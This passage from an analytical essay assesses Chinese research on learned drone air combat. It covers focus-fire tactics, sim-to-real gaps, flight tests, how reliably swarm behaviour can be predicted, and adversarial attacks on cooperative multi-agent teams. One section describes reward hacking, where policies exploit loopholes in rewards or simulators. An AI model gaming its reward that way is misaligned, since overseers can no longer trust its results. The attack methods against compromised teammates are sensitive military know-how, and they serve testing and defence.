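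The target prediction influences the aircraft's behavior indirectly, through the graph attention layers it shares with the policy. Training compares the prediction with the label and uses the error to adjust these layers. If the network gives the labeled target a probability of 0.5, the error is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11. Reducing the error pushes the shared layers to represent whatever distinguishes a good target, and the policy can use that information when it chooses commands.

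So the designers wrote in the preference behind the maneuver and left the agents to learn how to fly it in training. Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that they designed the task "to explicitly foster asymmetric cooperative behaviors". Focus-fire in DRG-MAPPO is therefore better described as encouraged than as emergent. The word "emergent" fits bait-and-flank somewhat better, though the evidence for it is thin.

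How a policy learned focus-fire matters because the tactic isn't always the best choice. Suppose each missile independently has a 50 percent chance of hitting. If two blue aircraft fire one missile each at the same enemy, they have a 75 percent chance of destroying it. If they fire at different enemies, they have the same 75 percent chance of destroying at least one, and a 25 percent chance of destroying both. Concentrating fire is better only when one missile makes another more likely to hit, for example when they arrive from directions that the target can't evade at the same time. A policy that learned focus-fire by winning would presumably use it mostly in such cases, while one that learned it from labels might also use it when it wastes missiles.

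The researchers trained versions without the target task and without the other main parts, compared their win rates, and concluded that all of the parts contributed to performance. To find out where focus-fire came from, they would have to count how often each version used it. If the version without the target task still focused its fire, it would be fair to call the tactic emergent.

### What the aircraft is allowed to know

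*A cognitive synergetic hierarchical framework for UAV swarm combat via speculative inference* states that under centralized training with decentralized execution, the policies that control the drones "rely strictly on local observations". Liu and colleagues say the same of DRG-MAPPO, but their formula for the policy contradicts that claim.

In that formula, one of the inputs for choosing a command is a quantity called c_global. The paper defines it as

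c_global = MLP([f_state; g_team])

where MLP is a small neural network, f_state is a summary of the state of the whole battle, and g_team is an average over both blue aircraft. The formula for choosing roles uses c_global as well. Taken literally, each aircraft would need to know in flight everything that the simulator knows, including the positions of enemies that neither blue aircraft has detected.

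This could be a notation error, and checking the code would show whether it is. If the formula is correct, it affects how we interpret the tactics. A fighter's radar mainly covers the area ahead, so an aircraft that flies wide to the side may lose track of its enemy. A leader with access to the whole state would not have this problem, so flanking would be easier for it than for a real aircraft.

Focus-fire has a similar difficulty. An aircraft observes how many missiles its partner has left, so it could notice when the partner fires one. Its listed observations do not include which enemy the missile is tracking, although the target labels depend on that. The aircraft could guess from the partner's position and direction of flight, or it could get the information over a data link. If it received the whole state as input, it might not need to guess.

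The researchers could rerun the cross-play with c_global removed from both policies. If the pair still drew fire with one aircraft and attacked with the other, the tactic would be possible with the information available to the aircraft according to the text. Without that test, the 87 and 69.9 percent results may come from a pair with more information than two real aircraft would have.

### The price of an exposed aircraft

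A commander offered a swarm that uses bait-and-flank would first want to know which aircraft becomes the bait and how often it survives. Neither can be read from the win rate. In DRG-MAPPO, the side with more survivors wins, so a pair that destroys both enemies but loses its supporter is scored as a win, the same as a pair that loses neither aircraft.

Whether training favors such an exchange depends on the reward function's penalty for losing an aircraft. Suppose a bold tactic wins 80 percent of fights and loses an average of one aircraft per fight, while a cautious tactic wins 70 percent and loses an average of half an aircraft. A win adds 100 points, a defeat subtracts 100, and there are no draws or rewards for kills.

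| Penalty for each lost aircraft | Bold tactic | Cautious tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 − 20 − 20 = 40 | 70 − 30 − 10 = 30 |
| 60 | 80 − 20 − 60 = 0 | 70 − 30 − 30 = 10 |

The break-even penalty is 40, and below it training favors the tactic that sacrifices more aircraft. Liu and colleagues penalize losses but give no values, so a reader can't work out how readily their policy sacrifices the supporter. How heavily a commander should weigh a loss also depends on what the aircraft carries, how many are left and whether anyone is on board, none of which was known when the penalty was set.

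The two aircraft also share the penalty for a destroyed aircraft as part of their reward. The supporter has its own penalty for an approaching missile, but otherwise has little more incentive than the leader to avoid being destroyed. This is useful for teamwork, but it would be alarming if the upper policy could assign the supporter's role to a crewed aircraft.

A red pair that recognizes the tactic could ignore the supporter acting as bait and attack the leader, which is alone on the flank. Testing against opponents that know the tactic would show a commander whether the blue pair has an alternative or loses an aircraft.

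### When a policy exploits its reward

Training can also produce unwanted behavior that nobody programmed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of doing the intended task. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A simulator can have loopholes too, for instance if it lets an aircraft turn more sharply than a real one could.

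Chinese researchers do not appear to have published a case of an air combat policy exploiting a flaw in its reward or simulator. The closest example is the policy that Feng and colleagues trained against one contest team. It probably exploited a weakness in that team's play, which is what it was meant to do.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that exploitation doesn't happen. The guide refers to a catalog with dozens of real examples from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning, and there is no obvious reason Chinese air combat simulators would be an exception. Researchers who notice exploitation usually correct the reward and retrain the policy, and they may never mention it in a paper about the finished system.

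Some papers on air combat show that designers anticipated a loophole in the reward. The reward in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) includes a penalty that shrinks as the aircraft approaches its opponent and reaches zero when they are in the same place. An aircraft could eliminate this penalty by ramming its opponent. The designers therefore give the final reward only for shooting the opponent down with a missile, not for destroying it in a collision.

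Other rules may leave a loophole. In *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021), the blue aircraft wins by reaching an advantageous position. It also receives a reward for winning if it survives while the red aircraft "overloads", which means exceeding its altitude or speed limits or pulling more than 10 g. Blue can earn this reward legitimately by forcing red into a turn it can't complete. But if the red policy often breaks the limits by itself, blue can collect the reward by staying out of the way, and its win rate will be higher than its fighting ability justifies.

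DRG-MAPPO's rules may contain a similar loophole. An episode ends when an aircraft leaves the area, and the side with more survivors wins. If blue leads by two aircraft to one, it could win early by flying one of them out of the area, provided that aircraft still counts as a survivor and the reward for winning exceeds the penalty for leaving. Liu and colleagues don't report that their policy does this, but they could check by counting blue's wins that ended when a blue aircraft left the area.

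## Does behavior learned in simulation carry over to real aircraft?

Liu and colleagues recorded bait-and-flank in a simulator. Two real aircraft running the same policy would fly through air that doesn't quite follow the simulator's equations. Their sensors would make errors, some of their messages would arrive late or not at all, and the enemy would not follow the red script. Specialists call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift, or the sim-to-real gap when a policy is trained in a simulator and used in the real world.

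### Where simulator and flight differ

An aircraft in a level turn flies a circle with a radius of

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is its speed, φ its bank angle and g the acceleration of gravity. At 180 meters per second, the starting speed in ACE-MAPPO, a bank of 60 degrees gives a radius of about 1.9 kilometers, and a quarter-turn takes about 17 seconds. Suppose the real aircraft has more drag than the simulated one and can hold only 50 degrees without slowing down. The radius is then about 2.8 kilometers and the quarter-turn takes about 24 seconds. A policy that had learned to turn away from a missile at the last safe moment would complete the turn seven seconds too late.

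Many designers leave the flying to ordinary control software, which can compensate for some of the difference between simulated and real aircraft. Sun and Tan tried this with a policy that requests a heading, an altitude and a speed. They trained it only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly four other simulated aircraft, with the control software adapted to each. It won 45.5 percent of its fights on average. The abstract doesn't give its win rate on the F-16, so it's unclear how much the win rate fell. The test was also easier than a move to real aircraft, because engineers adapting a controller to a simulated aircraft have its exact aerodynamics in the code.

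The simulator gives each ACE-MAPPO aircraft the enemy's exact closing speed, but a drone without a suitable radar may have to calculate it from successive distance measurements, which can magnify sensor errors. If two measurements a tenth of a second apart are each wrong by up to 10 meters, the calculated speed can be wrong by 200 meters per second. Averaging over more measurements reduces the error, but the policy then receives an older estimate.

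In the flight tests in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the learned interceptor had trouble keeping a moving aircraft in its field of view. A failed attempt could therefore mean either that the policy flew badly or that the drone had not seen its target well enough. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the aircraft with a virtual target that existed only as coordinates. After six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one, they concluded that the learned flying had carried over from simulation. These virtual-target tests did not address the problem of finding and following a real aircraft.

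The policy also received fewer updates in early flights, 10 to 20 per second compared with 40 to 50 in training. At a closing speed of 30 meters per second, the distance between an interceptor and its target shrinks by less than a meter between updates at the training rate, but by 1.5 to 3 meters at the flight rate.

In training, each engagement ended when the interceptor reached the target, so training never covered what to do next. In real flight, the interceptor flew through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of the six stationary-target engagements it maneuvered aggressively to find the target again. Armed drones still flying when a battle ends could also face a situation their training didn't cover.

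Lost messages are a bigger problem for a swarm than for a pair of drones. If each message has a 90 percent chance of arriving, independently of the others, a drone with one partner hears from it 90 percent of the time, but a drone with 19 partners hears from all of them only about 14 percent of the time. Policies that rely on neighbors' reports, such as the weighted mean-field method from the National University of Defense Technology, would often have to act on incomplete information.

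The remaining difference is the opponent. In *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025), people fought an agent trained through self-play on a 3D visual platform, and the agent won more than 75 percent of the time on average. This is a useful test because people can improvise in ways that a script can't, but the aircraft and the air were still simulated. The interceptor's tests used a real aircraft in real air, but the target didn't fight back.

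### What the usual remedies leave uncovered

One common remedy is to randomize the simulator. At the start of each episode, the software draws new values for the aircraft's weight and drag, the wind, the sensor errors and the message delays. The policy then has to work across a range of conditions, which the designers hope includes the real ones.

The designers choose that range, however, and dropping one message in ten at random does not prepare a swarm for a jammer that blocks every drone's messages for 30 seconds. Widening the range also makes a policy more cautious. A policy that must work whether a quarter-turn takes 17 or 24 seconds has to turn early every time, even in an aircraft that could have waited and taken a shot. A policy with memory could detect how slowly its aircraft responds and adjust, but ACE-MAPPO's policy has no memory.

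Another remedy is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real flight computer, and sometimes the autopilot and radios, to a simulator that feeds them artificial sensor data. This can reveal a processor that is too slow or software that fails on the actual equipment. But the air and the enemy are still simulated, and a radio on a bench won't lose contact the way it can in flight, when the aircraft banks and a wing blocks the antenna.

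Engineers can also record real flights and use the data to correct the simulator or train the policy further, but collecting enough data is difficult. According to Chen's *Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights*, a program from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a PLA institute in Sichuan, needed 800,000 simulated fights to win most of its encounters. At 90 seconds each, that many real fights would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous flying.

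Flight recordings come mostly from maneuvers the test team considered safe, so they contain few stalls or near-collisions, where a simulator is likely to be least accurate. Testers also have to repeat their tests after any further training.

### The 2023 dogfight

The same center conducted the best-known Chinese flight test of learned air combat. *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the test in the Chinese journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. The journal received the manuscript on October 8, 2022, so the flight took place before then.

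The main public account is the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, which describes a close-range fight between two small fixed-wing drones. A learned program running on an onboard Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer flew one drone, and a person flew the other from the ground. The person moved first, but the program countered and got behind the person's drone. The person then dived to lure the pursuer into the ground, but the program waited for the other drone to pull up. The person also tried a "rolling scissors", slowing suddenly and changing course so that the pursuer would overshoot. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the person could not get away.

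The newspaper describes only this one fight. It gives no total number of engagements and mentions no safety limits, such as a minimum distance between the drones or a minimum altitude. The journal's online record, which lists the authors, dates and references, doesn't include this information either. The team could evidently end a fight early, but the public account doesn't explain how.

One win shows that the program could fly and fight outside a simulator, which was a real achievement for 2022, but it isn't enough to estimate a win rate. The human was also at a disadvantage, because a remote pilot doesn't feel the aircraft move and may see little of what is around it.

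The program may have had better information than a combat aircraft would. According to the South China Morning Post, it made 1,000 decisions per second using data from sensors "on board the aircraft or from the ground". If the ground station sent it the other drone's position, the test avoided much of the difficulty of finding an enemy with sensors, since an enemy will not share its position. The decision rate may also have mattered less than it seems, because if new data arrived 20 times per second, for example, the program would have made 50 decisions on each set.

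The team, led by Jiangtao Huang, warned that limited computing power on an aircraft can severely reduce a program's performance, and that the real environment is more complex and less predictable than a simulator's mathematical models. They also said that the decision-making did not depend on any particular aircraft's hardware, which according to the newspaper means that the program could fly almost any PLA fighter. Sun and Tan's result gives some reason to doubt this, since their policy won fewer than half of its fights on unfamiliar aircraft, even with adapted controllers.

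Huang and Sheng Zhang, the first author of the 2023 paper, later worked with researchers from two universities on a more basic problem. In *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle*, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with proximal policy optimization, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends, and flew it in one scaled model aircraft. The network controlled the thrust and the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. It did not steer left or right, and there was no opponent.

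The task was modest, but it was a harder test of the aerodynamics than it appears because the network sent its commands directly to the elevator and engine, with no ordinary controller in between to correct for differences from the simulator. Quan and colleagues claimed only that the flight "preliminarily" verified the network's applicability and ability to generalize.

The United States has gone further with a single aircraft flown by a learned policy. Asia Times reported that the X-62A, a modified F-16, made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and fought a crewed F-16. The X-62A carried a pilot as a failsafe. Engineers reprogrammed its software almost daily, so the flights tested successive versions rather than one finished policy.

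### More than 200 drones on state television

On January 20, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a drone swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology. NDTV described the program in enough detail to distinguish what the footage showed from what was claimed.

| Subject | What the footage showed | What CCTV or the researchers claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Researchers watching the live status of multiple drones on a screen | One person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles |
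| Roles | A description of each drone as able to switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike | The drones divide the work through "autonomous negotiation" |
| Training | Nothing described | Extensive offline training in simulators and real flights gave the swarm strong autonomy |
| Jamming | Nothing described | Drones tested under interference could still plan their paths and search an area |

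DroneXL (2026) described the footage as showing a single operator directing 200 drones. As quoted by NDTV, CCTV described what one person "can control". This could refer to a flight with 200 drones in the air at once, or to a capacity the researchers inferred from smaller flights. The account gives no failure rate and mentions no opponent.

The report doesn't name a learning method either. In reinforcement learning, "offline" means learning from a fixed set of recordings without trying new actions, but in everyday use it may just mean that the training took place before the mission. The report also doesn't specify what the drones learned. They could have learned to recognize targets in camera images while following tactics that people had written.

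The phrase "autonomous negotiation" fits rules written by an engineer at least as well as learned behavior. For example, drones can divide work among themselves using a simple hand-written auction, in which each drone reports its distance from a target and the nearest takes the job.

Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that drones facing jamming could plan their own routes and carry out a "coverage search". If each drone is assigned its own strip of the area before takeoff, it can search that strip without receiving any messages. Coordinating an attack on a moving enemy without messages would be much harder.

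Other displays leave the same questions open. In March 2026, state media showed the Atlas system, which carries CETC's logo. According to EurAsian Times (2026), one truck carries and launches 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can control up to 96. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) says CETC engineers claimed on state television that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Drones following a preprogrammed plan could also do that, at least until the enemy destroyed some of them or the targets moved.

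CETC's own research institute cautioned in September 2026 that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

### Has a learned team flown?

Haibin Duan and coauthors from the National University of Defense Technology, CETC, AVIC and several universities reviewed drone research from 2025 in *2025年无人机热点回眸* (Duan, Mei and colleagues, 2026). They report no flight test in which a MARL policy controlled several aircraft in combat. The MARL studies they highlight mostly concern communications, such as using drones to relieve a busy cellular network.

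The closest flight in their review comes from Danping Zou's team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which trained a network in simulation and put it on real drones. The drones flew through forests and around moving obstacles at 20 meters per second using only their onboard sensors. Several drones also coordinated without communicating. This is strong evidence that learned flying can carry over, even to a group. However, the drones were navigating without an opponent. The training also wasn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because it used a physics model to calculate directly how a change in the controls would alter the flight path.

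MARL-trained teams have faced opponents in small indoor tests of EMFAC and of Wu and colleagues' pursuers, but motion-capture systems supplied the positions. No public account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a MARL-trained team fighting outdoors and finding opponents with its own sensors, though the PLA could have tested this in secret.

Flights by single aircraft using learned policies can't show whether team tactics carry over from simulation, because in a team each aircraft's errors change the conditions its partner faces. In bait-and-flank, if the leader's quarter-turn takes 24 seconds instead of 17, the supporter is exposed to enemy fire for seven seconds longer than in training. The tactic can fail even if both aircraft fly safely and follow their policies.

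Aircraft that run the same network can also make the same mistake at the same time. If low sunlight causes one drone to mistake a cloud for an enemy, nearby drones that see the same cloud may turn toward it too. A test with one drone could reveal the error, but not whether other drones would correct it, follow the first drone or collide.

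## Can a commander predict what a learned swarm will do?

The public record contains no outdoor combat tests of a MARL-trained team, so commanders have to forecast how such a swarm will behave mainly from simulated battles. How good the forecast can be depends on whether the commander wants to know the swarm's outcome, its conduct or its worst case. The outcome is whether the swarm will win. Its conduct is where the drones will fly, what they will attack and when they will stop. The worst case is the most harmful thing the swarm might do, even if only once in thousands of missions.

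A swarm can be predictable in one of these respects and not in the others. Suppose its task is to clear enemy drones from a stretch of coast, and it wins 95 of 100 simulated battles. In half of those wins it stays over the sea, and in the rest it chases the enemy over a town. The commander can expect a win but can't tell whether the fighting will reach the town. If the simulator contained no civilian helicopters, the battles also don't show whether the swarm would fire at one.

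### What the published results measure

The Chinese combat studies described so far mostly measure outcomes. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reported win rates and average rewards, and each illustrated the agents' behavior with a single engagement. The groups led by Feng and Wu also relied mainly on win rates. The Beihang study of EMFAC came closer to measuring behavior because it also tracked collisions.

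Win rates are a sensible way for researchers to compare algorithms, but a commander can't tell from them how often an aircraft left its area. Average reward doesn't help much either. DRG-MAPPO's average reward settled at about 950, but that total combines wins, kills, losses, good pointing and penalties for crossing the boundary, so quite different behavior could produce the same number.

The simulator computes every position and every launch, so testers could also report how the drones behaved in the same episodes with little extra work. Suppose that in 200 test episodes the farthest any drone strays outside its area is 3 kilometers. If the next mission takes place under the same conditions, the chance that a drone will stray farther than that is 1 in 201, because each of the 201 runs is equally likely to be the one with the farthest stray. The tests don't show how much farther that drone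 would go.

### What 200 trials can show

Suppose testers run 200 episodes with a finished policy and blue wins 174 of them, or 87 percent. (This matches DRG-MAPPO's peak win rate in training, but the trial itself is invented.) The true win rate is the share that blue would win over an unlimited number of such episodes, and it could be somewhat higher or lower. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 percent of the time. One common method, the Wilson interval, is

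(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of wins, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent. With p at 0.87 and n at 200, the center is 0.863 and the margin 0.047, so the true win rate is probably between 82 and 91 percent. A commander can plan with that. Out of every 100 missions, somewhere between 9 and 18 would end without a win.

Rare events are much harder to predict. Suppose no drone attacked a forbidden target in any of the 200 trials. If the true chance of a violation is q per mission, the chance of 200 clean trials is (1 − q)²⁰⁰. When q is 1.5 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so by the usual standard the testers can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a commander who launched 50 missions would have a 53 percent chance of at least one violation.

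As a rule of thumb, n trials without a violation rule out violation rates above roughly 3/n. To support a claim that violations occur less than once in 10,000 missions, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second violation.

Running 30,000 episodes in simulation is feasible. At up to 15 minutes each, they amount to at most 7,500 hours of flight, which a hundred simulators running in real time could finish in a little over three days.

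Retraining can invalidate the calculation. Suppose every version of a policy has a true violation rate of 1 percent. Each version then has a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 trials without a violation. If the designers retrain after each failure and test up to 20 versions, the chance that one of them passes is about 94 percent, even though that version is no safer than the ones they rejected. The testers would have to give it a new set of trials and count only those.

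### Conditions the tests did not cover

All of these figures assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which the swarm will fight, and even then they describe an average. If one mission in 40 takes place in low sunlight over water, 200 trials will include about five such missions. Five clean trials are compatible with a violation rate as high as 45 percent in that light. The trials set no limit on the violation rate for anything missing from the simulator, so 30,000 clean trials without fishing boats are no evidence about how the swarm treats fishing boats.

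Distribution shift makes behavior hard to predict because a neural network produces a command for any input, including inputs that never occurred in training. Training adjusted the network's weights to do well in the situations it generated, and the network's behavior in other situations is a side effect of those adjustments. The command doesn't show whether the situation is familiar, and a drone may choose "launch missile" with a probability of 0.99 in a situation completely unlike those in training.

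Testers can add disturbances to the simulator, but success against one kind is weak evidence of success against others. The best evidence for this comes from Li, Mao and colleagues, most of whom work at Beihang, in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The lead author, Simin Li, also led several studies discussed below and is not the Chengwei Li who led the work on ACE-MAPPO. The researchers trained teams with three algorithms, including MAPPO, on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadcopters, traffic signals and power grids, then disturbed the trained teams in 13 ways. Some disturbances put errors into the agents' observations, some altered their actions, and one changed physical properties such as mass. With different training settings and repeated runs, this came to 82,620 experiments.

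A team's ability to cope with errors in its actions did not predict how well it coped with errors in its observations. Its ability to cope with a small disturbance to every agent also did not predict how it would handle a larger one to a single agent. Teams that did well without disturbance tended to do well under mild disturbance, but this link weakened as the disturbance grew. None of the tasks was air combat, but if the same pattern holds there, a high win rate in a clean simulator is fair evidence of how a swarm will perform in a slightly noisy battle, and poor evidence if the battle is heavily jammed.

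Simin Li and colleagues also separated robustness, which is performance during a disturbance, from resilience, which is recovery after it ends. If a jammer scattered a swarm for 30 seconds, the swarm might fight adequately on its own during the jamming but then fail to regroup because it had rarely started from scattered positions in training. Both properties could keep changing after ordinary performance had leveled off, so a flat win-rate curve doesn't show that a policy's behavior under stress has settled. Choosing better training settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35 percent and resilience by 60 percent.

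### Small differences that spread

In a swarm, a slight change to one drone can alter what all the others do. Suppose 20 drones in a row face 21 targets. Drone 1 is almost midway between targets 1 and 2, drone 2 between targets 2 and 3, and so on, with each drone slightly closer to the lower-numbered target. The drones choose in order, and each takes the nearest free target. Drone 1 takes target 1, drone 2 takes target 2, and so on down the row, leaving only target 21 untaken.

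Now suppose a gust moves drone 1 two meters, so that target 2 is closer than target 1. Drone 1 takes target 2, which forces drone 2 to take target 3, and so on down the row until drone 20 takes target 21. The swarm still attacks 20 targets, as forecast, but every drone has a different target. If target 21 is a fishing boat that the swarm's sensors have misidentified, a two-meter shift at the other end of the row has led to an attack on it.

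A person wrote the rule in this example, so anyone can trace the chain of events. Learned policies can have similar tipping points that nobody wrote down. An aircraft that always takes its most probable command might give "turn left" a probability of 0.41 and "turn right" 0.40. A tiny change in its observations can then reverse the turn, and its partner reacts to a different situation. Testers can look for this by repeating an episode with one starting position moved by a meter and comparing the flight paths. If the swarm keeps winning but the paths soon differ widely, the commander can predict the mission's result but not where the drones will go.

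Learned teams can also fail without any disturbance or enemy interference. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a search for starting positions from which agents work at cross-purposes. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same total reward from the same situation. If one agent's network predicts 100 and another's predicts 20, at least one is wrong, and the two agents may be acting on incompatible predictions. The method runs only the episodes that start with a large gap between predictions. In most setups across four small benchmark environments, it exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm search.

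The check covers only the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that develop later. It also needs a separate value estimate from each agent, but MAPPO trains one shared critic, so testers couldn't apply the method directly to ACE-MAPPO or DRG-MAPPO. Gross and colleagues counted any unusually low reward as a failure, so in some of their cases one agent may have played badly without any breakdown in coordination.

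Testers need random trials to estimate how often a swarm fails and targeted trials to find out how bad its failures can be. If 30 of 100 targeted episodes fail, the swarm will not necessarily fail in 30 percent of its missions, because the testers picked the episodes most likely to go wrong.

### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

An enemy also picks the conditions the swarm faces. If the swarm fails in only one situation in 10,000, but the enemy learns to create that situation, the swarm can fail every time.

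The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program, called an adversarial policy, won more than 97 percent of its games. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and its method was simple enough for human experts to copy without a computer. The same attack worked on other very strong Go programs without further training.

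In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defenses: training on hand-constructed positions that resembled the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original one.

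A policy with an excellent win rate may still be easy to beat. The tests that Chinese groups have published don't show whether this is true of their air combat policies. In DRG-MAPPO's cross-play, for example, none of the opponents had trained specifically to defeat it. A stronger test would freeze the blue policy and train a red team against it for as long as practical.

Attacking a swarm is harder than attacking a Go program in some ways. The Go researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy air force would need a copy of the swarm's policy, perhaps from a crashed drone, or a good imitation. It would also have to carry out the attack with real aircraft, in wind and with imperfect sensors. But the Go attack also succeeded against other programs, which suggests that training against an imitation could sometimes work. Go players can see the whole board, and Tseng and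 colleagues considered the game a favorable case for building a robust program.

### One compromised teammate

Cooperation creates another weakness, because each drone bases its actions partly on what its teammates do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), at Beihang and several partner institutions, studied what happens when an attacker controls one member of a team. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, they borrowed the idea of minority influence from social psychology, where it means a few people swaying a majority.

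The compromised agent learns by trial and error in a simulator while its teammates' policies stay fixed. It earns reward when the team does badly, plus a bonus for drawing its teammates toward actions that hurt the whole team. A second learning program identifies those actions. The bonus counts only the agent's influence on its teammates, because otherwise the agent could collect it by following them without changing what they do. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the other agents' networks or tamper with their sensors.

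The researchers tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Over ten physical runs per method, it did more damage on average than four earlier attacks. In photographs of the final positions, one healthy robot had joined the compromised one instead of the main group. In the photographs for the earlier attacks, the healthy robots had gathered as usual. The effect was modest, at one robot out of nine, but it showed that behavior learned in simulation could mislead real machines.

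The simulated results are more worrying for a combat team. The attack outperformed competing attacks in 10 of 12 tasks, six of them StarCraft battles. In a battle of 10 units against 11, nine of the team's ten units were still running exactly the policy their designers had trained, but they split up and reached the enemy at different times, so the first to arrive faced the whole enemy force. They also scattered their shots over many targets instead of focusing their fire.

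Simin Li and colleagues present the attack both as a threat and as a way to test teams before use. The test probably understates the danger, because the attacker always controlled the first agent on the list, even if another would have done more damage.

Choosing the most damaging members is hard because there are so many possible groups. A swarm of 40 has 9,880 possible groups of three, and a swarm of 1,000 has more than 10¹³⁹ groups of 100. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) use recordings of normal operation to estimate the harm and pick the agents one at a time, which avoids training a new attacker for every group. They report better results than other methods on 17 of 18 tasks. A commander could use the resulting list to decide which drones most need protection, though the list may change as the swarm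 moves.

### Defenses so far

One defense is to train each agent to account for teammates that may be compromised. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each agent continually updates its estimate of the chance that each teammate is compromised. In computing, a "Byzantine" component keeps working but can't be trusted.

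Suppose a drone starts with a 1 percent estimate of the probability that its partner is compromised. At a certain moment, a compromised partner would turn away from the fight 80 percent of the time, and a healthy one 5 percent. After one such turn, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14 percent. A second independent turn raises it to 72 percent and a third to 98 percent. In the Beihang system, a network learns to approximate this calculation from the agent's own observations.

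The benefit showed in a StarCraft battle of four units against three enemies. In an undefended team, a compromised unit drew two teammates away and left the last to face all three enemies. The defended team kept protecting its damaged units and concentrating its fire. Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, its reward was about 25 percent higher than the alternatives' in StarCraft and about 6 percent higher in two simpler games. But the teams were small, and the researchers assumed a single attacker that controlled the same agent throughout. Teammates would have little reason to suspect a compromised agent that behaved normally until the decisive moment.

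*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts one StarCraft unit and then the units best placed to help it. In the battles it illustrates, an ordinary team loses, while a team trained against this attack wins. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses attacks on the links between agents and tests its defense on formation control.

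*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) argues that protecting the links between agents isn't enough, because a compromised agent can do damage through its own actions. Checking a drone's messages, for example, won't stop it from ramming its neighbor. The paper's defense assumes a centralized policy, which would be hard to use in a swarm that must operate without a link to headquarters.

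A teammate trained to expose a team's flaws usually learns plain sabotage, such as blocking everyone's way, according to *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Testers then learn only that a team fails when a member wrecks the mission. The paper's method allows only behavior that would make sense alongside some possible partner. This could help testers find out how a swarm works with a cooperative but unfamiliar teammate, such as a drone running last year's software.

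Together these methods give designers a better chance of finding and repairing weaknesses before an enemy can exploit them. The experience with Go is a reason not to treat a repaired policy as safe until someone has trained a new attacker against it.

### Are human units any easier to predict?

Commanders have always sent out units whose behavior they could not fully predict. Pilots get tired, misread orders and chase targets they were told to leave alone. Nobody asks a squadron to show that it will break its rules of engagement less than once in 10,000 missions, and nobody could check. At 50 full exercises a year, a squadron would need 600 years to fly the 30,000 required for such a test. It would also change between exercises as its members learned, left or were promoted. A swarm's learned policy stays the same once it is frozen, and testers can return it to the moment before a mistake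 and run it again.

This argument is strong, and it may well be right about outcomes under familiar conditions. A learned swarm with 30,000 relevant trials could be easier to forecast than a newly formed squadron. Its weak point is the assumption that the trials are relevant, since a simulator can repeat the same error about radar or weather in every trial, while exercises, though few, take place in real conditions.

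Human units also fail in more varied ways than aircraft that all run the same network. Suppose each aircraft has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a fishing boat for a warship, and a rule requires three aircraft to agree before any of them attacks. All three will be wrong about once in a million times if their mistakes are independent, but nearly once in a hundred if they run the same network and have nearly the same view of the boat. In the second case, the rule provides hardly any protection. Three crews trained at the same school would not be fully independent either, but they differ in experience and temperament, so one of them may hesitate.

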